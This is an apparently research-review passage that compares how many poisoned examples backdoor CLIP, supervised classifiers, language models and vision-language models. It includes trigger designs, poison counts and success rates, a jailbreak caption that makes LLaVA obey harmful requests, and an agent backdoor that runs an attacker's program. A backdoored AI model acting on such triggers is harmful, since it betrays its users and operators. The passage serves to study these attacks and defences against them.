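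If a classifier's cross-entropy loss on a cat photograph mislabelled "banana" falls below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, then "banana" has more than half the probability. The classifier must then answer "banana" for that image, apart from any effect of the random crops and similar changes used in training. With CLIP, a loss below $\log 2$ on the image-to-text half of the loss means only that the photograph is closer to its false caption than to the other captions in that batch. It doesn't guarantee that, among the prompts used for classification, the photograph will be closest to "a photo of a banana".

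In principle, one mislabelled copy is enough to poison a supervised classifier. Shafahi and colleagues call this attack straightforward because a model that overfits will reproduce the false label. One image in ImageNet's 1.28 million is 0.00008 percent, slightly less than the 0.0001 percent of poisoned data that misled about 40 percent of the CLIP models. But Shafahi and colleagues don't measure how often a single copy works, and a network may not memorise every example. Schneider and colleagues found that their model learned the random-grid backdoor only after about 70 epochs, when it began to overfit, so stopping training earlier could have prevented the backdoor. The face recognition experiment provides stronger evidence because the researchers tested the five noisy copies directly.

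Carlini and Terzis expect contrastive models to memorise more than supervised models. This could offset the advantage of a false label, but they don't test a supervised model.

### Equal budgets without captions

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared supervised and contrastive training more directly in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, though only on images. They poisoned 1 percent of the data and used the same ResNet-18 network for both. To get roughly similar accuracy, they trained supervised models for 20 epochs and contrastive models for 500. Their main trigger strengthened certain fine patterns across the picture. They added it only to images of the target class, so the labels stayed correct.

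| Dataset | Supervised | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 98.4% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack was less than half as successful against the models that learned without labels as against the supervised model. On CIFAR-10, it worked better against SimCLR and MoCo than against the supervised model. The results therefore don't support a general rule that contrastive training is easier or harder to backdoor than supervised training.

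Li and colleagues used the same poisoned images, with a patch trigger, for supervised and contrastive training. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded on 31.5 percent of images with the supervised model, 33.2 percent with SimCLR, 49.2 percent with BYOL and 53.1 percent with MoCo. These results suggest that contrastive models are slightly easier to attack. But in another test with the same patch size, the rates were 57.0 percent for SimCLR and 34.6 percent for BYOL, so the results seem to vary too much between tests to establish a small difference.

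Li and colleagues also included one supervised attack with false labels, because the version with correct labels worked poorly. This attack used a different trigger for each image and succeeded on 96.4 to 99.2 percent of images across the three datasets, making it the most consistent attack in their main comparison. This fits the idea that control over labels matters, although the trigger also differed from those in the other attacks.

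*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) notes that existing poisoning attacks on self-supervised models, which train without labels, were mostly less effective than attacks on supervised ones. It asks whether self-supervised models are naturally resistant.

### A trigger with something to predict

In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, in some cases almost to zero within a few epochs. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at similar speeds. A detector that looks for a rapidly falling loss caught 92.8 percent of the poison in the supervised CIFAR-10 data when it flagged 1 percent of the images, but it caught 2.4 percent in the contrastive data.

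Supervised models also separated poisoned images from clean images of the target class in their embeddings, even though both had the same label, whereas contrastive models mixed them. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31 percent of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were poisoned, and a similar share were other clean images of that class.

Li and colleagues suggest that a supervised model can learn the trigger from the poisoned images and what objects look like from the clean ones. Without labels, the model has to use both the trigger, which connects the poisoned images to each other, and the rest of the picture, which connects them to the target class.

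If so, a very strong trigger should make attacks on a contrastive model less successful by drowning out the content. Li and colleagues found this with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded 57.0 percent of the time with a patch size of 5 and 0.1 percent with a size of 10. Attacks on BYOL and MoCo did better at size 10, but their success rates fell almost to zero at size 20. In supervised models, the success rate quickly rose to around 100 percent as the trigger grew and stayed there.

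CLIP with false captions resembles the supervised case more closely. A patch is enough to predict a caption about bananas, just as it is enough to predict the label "banana". Earlier measurements also showed poisoned images in a tight group away from the clean data. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, after one epoch, poisoned pairs already matched better than almost all clean pairs. (At lower rates, they lagged behind, so the resemblance is incomplete.)

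The type of loss seems to be a poor guide to how a backdoor works. SimCLR and CLIP both use InfoNCE, but only CLIP trains on captions, which an attacker can pair with the patch. A supervised classifier trained with cross-entropy would give the attacker much the same opportunity if its labels were hashtags on uploaded photographs.

### Training both ways on the same images

None of these experiments trains a supervised model and a CLIP model on the same captioned images with the same poison. In a related experiment, Truong and colleagues added other losses to a supervised classifier, including a contrastive loss that pulls together images with the same label. The added losses usually made backdoors less successful, though some had no effect or made them slightly more successful. This weakly suggests that a contrastive loss does not create the problem by itself. The evidence is weak because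 the false labels and the original loss were still present.

Researchers could compare the two losses more directly by training two ResNet-50s on ImageNet, one with cross-entropy on the labels and the other with CLIP's loss, using "a photo of a" followed by the class name as each caption. They would put the same patch on the same images in both training sets, then give those images the label "banana" in one set and the caption "a photo of a banana" in the other. The optimizer, batch size and number of epochs would also have to match, because settings like these may have caused large differences between the CLIP experiments. Repeating the test with different numbers of poisoned images would show whether poisoning takes fewer false examples with one loss than with the other.

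Identical captions would complicate the test. In a batch of 1,024 images from 1,000 equally common classes, an image has about a 64 percent chance of sharing its class, and therefore its caption, with at least one other image. CLIP's loss would count those identical captions as wrong matches, so the researchers would need to run the test both with and without them among the negatives.

A second test could use web captions, with the supervised labels taken from class names in the text. Comparing the two tests would help show how much the variety of natural captions matters. For targeted poisoning, the supervised model might well need less poison, because its loss directly rewards the wrong answer the attacker wants. If CLIP needed less, its stronger tendency to memorise would be one of the first explanations to check.

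## Comparison with next-token training

A supervised classifier differs from CLIP in both its labels and its loss. Next-token training keeps the free-form captions and changes the loss, so in principle it is a better test of what the contrastive objective adds. Multimodal language models learn this way, predicting an image's caption, or the answer to a question about the image, one token at a time. In practice, researchers have poisoned these models under such different conditions that few results can be compared directly with those for CLIP.

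### One false caption, token by token

Let I be an image and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of its caption. In the form used by Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, the loss on this pair is

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},I)$$

where $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position t. (The model may also receive a question or instruction, left out here.) During training, the model gets the caption's real preceding tokens, whatever it would have written itself.

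Suppose an attacker captions a photograph of a cat "a photo of a banana", and each word is one token. A partly trained model might give these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss | Pull towards the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| photo | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| of | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| banana | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

At each position, the model applies a softmax over its whole vocabulary, so the training step has the same form as a supervised classifier's, with tokens as the classes. The last column is 1 minus the token's probability.

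The caption "a photo of a cat" would produce the same first four rows, so only the last row contains false information. "Banana" accounts for 73 percent of the loss but only about a third of the total pull, because a token's pull can't exceed 1, however unlikely the token is. Averaging then divides each pull by the number of tokens, so one false word keeps a fifth of its pull in this caption and a hundredth in a description of 100 tokens.

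If the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 in the last position, the step pushes away from "cat" with a weight of 0.9, before averaging. This push does not depend on the rest of the batch, as with supervised labels and unlike in CLIP.

### One vector or many words

CLIP's loss compares one embedding per image with one per caption (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024, *Semantic Shield*), so the exact wording of a false caption matters little. In next-token training, the model has to raise the probability of each false word in its own context, and false captions such as "a photo of a banana" and "ripe bananas at the market" put the false words after different words. Varied wording should therefore help the attacker less directly, although a large model may carry over what it learns from one phrasing to another.

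An attack on CLIP only has to make the model rank the attacker's label first on the user's list. A generative model has no such list, so the attack has to make it write the attacker's text. If a user asks "What is in this picture?", the answer may begin with words that were in none of the poisoned captions.

Longer texts give the model more chances to sample a wrong token. If it samples each of ten tokens correctly with probability 0.95, it produces the whole text about 60 percent of the time. But the image matters mainly for the first token or two, because the model can predict the rest of a memorised sentence from its beginning.

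A generative attack can also leave most of the caption true. Lyu and colleagues made a model describe a picture accurately and add the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection". In CLIP, an added phrase can only shift the embedding of the whole caption.

### About 250 documents at every size

The best evidence on how much poisoned data it takes to attack next-token training comes from text-only models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents inserted at random.

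The trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers then had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then visibly degraded.

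The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 percent for the 600-million-parameter model with the standard amount of data.

Gibberish is unusually easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters at poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

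As with next-token training, the success of backdoor attacks on CLIP depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. So contrastive training is not the only kind in which the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

### Why 250 documents can't be compared with three pairs

The poisoning figures for CLIP and next-token training measure different things, for the reasons shown in the table. Three image-caption pairs were enough for Carlini and Terzis, but that does not mean CLIP is about 80 times easier to poison.

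| | Language models | CLIP, one photograph | CLIP, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 250 documents | 3 pairs | 300 pairs |
| Exposures in training | 250, if each appears once | 90 | 9,000 |
| False text per example | 400 to 900 tokens | one caption | one caption |
| Has to work on | any text with the trigger | one known photograph | any image with the patch |
| Success means | perplexity rises by more than 50 | one chosen label out of 1,000 | one chosen label out of 1,000 |
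| Result | every model | 40% of models | about 50% of images |

The backdoor column is the closer match, but the similarity between 250 documents and 300 image-text pairs is a coincidence. The CLIP models trained on each pair 30 times. The documents contained far more false text, roughly 160,000 random tokens in total. The document experiment counted any gibberish as a success, and neither experiment could have used the other's measure.

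### When a constant count is not enough

The number of poisoned examples needed still depends on the model, the trigger and the behaviour. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models that write one-sentence summaries of computer code, using a line of code that never runs as the trigger. An attack counted as successful only if the model's output exactly matched the attacker's sentence.

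One experiment tested 20 poisoned functions in datasets of different sizes. With a fixed trigger, the attack's success rate on the model CodeT5 stayed above 70 percent from 100,000 to 300,000 functions, then fell to about 2 percent at 454,451. Another model, PLBART, did not learn the backdoor from any dataset of up to 300,000 functions. The sudden drop on CodeT5 resembles the one on CLIP with 75 patched pairs.

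The poisoning rate alone was an even worse predictor of whether an attack would work. At 0.01 percent, one poisoned function among 10,000 had no effect on CodeT5, but an attack with 20 among 200,000 succeeded.

A harder behaviour may need many more examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it came across a rare string of symbols. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the model to act as an agent. With 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, ten times the number that produced gibberish, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, the figure was 20 percent.

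The clean training afterwards partly explains the difference from the gibberish result. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor directly after pretraining, and report that their pretraining attacks did not survive later clean training.

Hu and colleagues also found that the content of poisoned text can matter more than its resemblance to the situation where the trigger appears. In another test, where the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose led to 92.7 percent success, compared with 3.2 percent for sample conversations that demonstrated it. CLIP has no obvious counterpart to this effect, since it learns only which captions match which images.

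Poison rate remains the natural measure for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of a language model's training tokens without any trigger. They found that perplexity on clean text rose by a fraction of roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A backdoor does not depend on the poison rate in this way because clean data rarely contains the trigger, which is also true for CLIP.

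### What a larger batch does

In next-token training, the other examples in a batch do not appear in a poisoned example's loss. If $g_i$ is the gradient for example i, a batch of B examples moves the weights by

$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and each $g_i$ is the same whatever else is in the batch. A larger batch gives the poison a smaller share of the step. CLIP averages over the batch too, but a larger batch also changes each pair's gradient by adding more wrong captions.

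Wang and colleagues measured the effect of batch size with 10 poisoned functions among 10,000, a rate of 0.1 percent. Averaged over three models and three kinds of trigger, the attack's success rate fell from above 80 percent with a batch size of 1 to below 5 percent with a batch size of 32.

We would expect this from dilution. In batches of 32, the ten poisoned functions nearly always fall into ten different batches, so the number of steps that include poison hardly changes. But each poisoned function is now one of 32 examples in its step instead of the only one.

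However, the experiment did not isolate dilution, because larger batches also meant fewer updates. Over ten epochs, the models made 100,000 updates with a batch size of 1 but only about 3,130 with a batch size of 32, so they learned less from the clean data too. PLBART scored 2.7 for summary quality with the largest batches, compared with 18.3 for a clean model trained with a batch size of 1. A model that can barely write a summary will probably not write the attacker's sentence either. But the other two models kept most of their quality, with scores above 17 out of about 19, and Wang and colleagues report the same trend for every model, so poor general learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A cleaner test would keep the number of updates equal or raise the step size along with the batch size.

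Souly and colleagues found that it took more poisoned examples in total to poison a model when they made up 50 percent of a batch than when they made up 10 percent. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and extra examples in the same batch do not add steps. If so, an attacker benefits from spreading poisoned examples across batches, which happens anyway when the attacker's documents land at random places in a huge dataset.

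Adding clean data can make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it gave German answers to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael.

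Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task with the name, so the model can't learn from them which of the two goes with German. The clean lists show the task without the name, which leaves the name as the only cue for German. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier trained with false labels, so it is not specific to next-token training. It depends on the mix of the whole dataset, and the gradient formula above still holds for every batch, but dilution within a batch and dilution within a dataset can have opposite effects.

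### Poisoning models that write about images

Generative vision-language models should be the closest comparison with CLIP, but the attacks on them described here all poison fine-tuning, not pretraining. By that stage the model has already learned to write and to interpret images, and its image encoder is usually frozen. The poisoned examples also make up a much larger share of the data than in the attacks on CLIP.

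| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Success means that the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ImgTrojan* | 1 | about 9,200 | obeys harmful requests when given the poisoned image | 60% or 0% |
| *Shadowcast* | 50 | 3,500 | names the attacker's concept and not the true one | over 95% or over 80% |
| *BackdoorVLM*, small patch | roughly 200 | 20,000 | refuses to answer | 0% |
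| *BackdoorVLM*, blended pattern | roughly 200 | 20,000 | refuses to answer | 97.3% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 3,000 | 3,000 | adds a fixed phrase to its caption | 99.9% |

In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the attack closest to targeted poisoning of CLIP. They replaced an image's caption with a text known to make chatbots ignore their safety rules, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model. In testing, they showed the model the same image, asked for a description and then made a harmful request. With one poisoned image in the training data, the model complied 60 percent of the time with one attacker text as the caption and never with another. A model trained on clean data complied 8.8 percent of the time.

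One false caption can therefore be enough in next-token training too. But this was one image among 9,198, and the attacker's text exploited a weakness that the language model already had. (The paper's table of datasets gives this rate as 0.0001 percent, but one in 9,198 is about 0.01 percent.)

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, used captions that look correct. To make LLaVA-1.5 mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden, they altered pictures of Biden to have features like those of Trump pictures and paired them with descriptions of Biden. This is the frog-and-aeroplane method from supervised learning, with descriptions instead of labels. With 50 poisoned examples, the attack worked on new pictures of Trump more than 95 percent of the time. A similar attack on dashboard warning lights succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

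The attack worked with batches of 128, so large batches do not stop such attacks when the poison rate is high enough. With 50 poisoned examples among 3,550, an average batch contains almost two. The attack also worked with differently worded questions, so the model did not need the exact context of the training text to produce the attacker's answer.

Lyu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who carries out the fine-tuning and can change the loss. With the ordinary next-token loss, the model added the attacker's phrase to its output for 99.9 percent of images with the trigger patch, but also for 62.7 percent of clean images. Modifying the loss removed this side effect, but an attacker who can only add captions to a dataset could not do that.

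### Patches and text triggers

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two models under the same settings. In LLaVA-1.5, with about 1 percent of the training data poisoned, a small patch never made the model refuse, while a pattern blended over the whole image did so 97.3 percent of the time. In Qwen2.5-VL, the patch worked 5.2 percent of the time and the blended pattern 64.3 percent.

A patch seems to have worked better on CLIP than on LLaVA-1.5. On CLIP, about 230 to 300 poisoned pairs gave success rates from 50 to 100 percent. LLaVA-1.5's frozen image encoder can't fully explain the difference, because raising the poison rate to 5 percent brought the patch's success to 99.3 percent with the encoder still frozen. The number of exposures may matter more. Two epochs with 200 poisoned examples give 400 exposures, compared with 9,000 in Carlini and Terzis's experiment.

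Triggers in the user's text made both models refuse almost 100 percent of the time, even at the lower rate. When the researchers trained the models with one trigger in the text and another in the image, the text trigger alone usually worked about as well as both together, but the image trigger alone did not make either model refuse. The models evidently learned the easier cue and mostly ignored the other. The amount of poisoned data needed to attack a generative model therefore depends heavily on where the trigger is.

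Later studies mostly use a similar setup. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) adds 50 poisoned examples to 5,000 clean ones in its 1 percent setting and counts how often the model writes a chosen word. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses things visible in the picture as triggers and trains only the adapter that connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) fine-tunes on 3,500 clean pairs and tests whether the backdoor extends to trigger-target pairs that were not in the poisoned data.

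*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests a defence. It poisons 10 percent of 3,000 examples by default and raises the rate when an attack is too weak. Such rates are partly a convention, like the 1 percent in older supervised work, so they don't show that generative models need a thousand times as much poison as CLIP.

### What a direct comparison would need

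Experiments on next-token training have found, for example, that poisoning succeeds less often with larger batches and that text triggers work better than small patches. The differences between next-token and contrastive training are mostly deduced from their loss formulas. The next-token loss covers every token, compares each one with the whole vocabulary and does not depend on the rest of the batch. Researchers have not tested whether this makes a false caption more or less harmful than it is in CLIP.

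A direct test would be to train an image encoder from scratch on Conceptual Captions with a captioning loss, using the same poisoned pairs as in the CLIP experiments. This is feasible, since Radford and colleagues first trained an image encoder from scratch with a captioning loss, though it learned more slowly than CLIP.

The test could also use CLIP's measure of success. Instead of letting the model write freely, the researchers would compare the probabilities it gives to the class prompts. The shared words cancel:

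$$\log\frac{p(\text{a photo of a banana}\mid I)}{p(\text{a photo of a cat}\mid I)}=\log\frac{p(\text{banana}\mid\text{a photo of a},I)}{p(\text{cat}\mid\text{a photo of a},I)}$$

The attack would succeed if the model scored the attacker's class highest, as in zero-shot classification. Because the captioning model learns more slowly, the researchers would have to compare it with the contrastive model both after equal numbers of epochs and at equal accuracy. Otherwise, the captioning model could appear to resist poisoning only because it had learned less.
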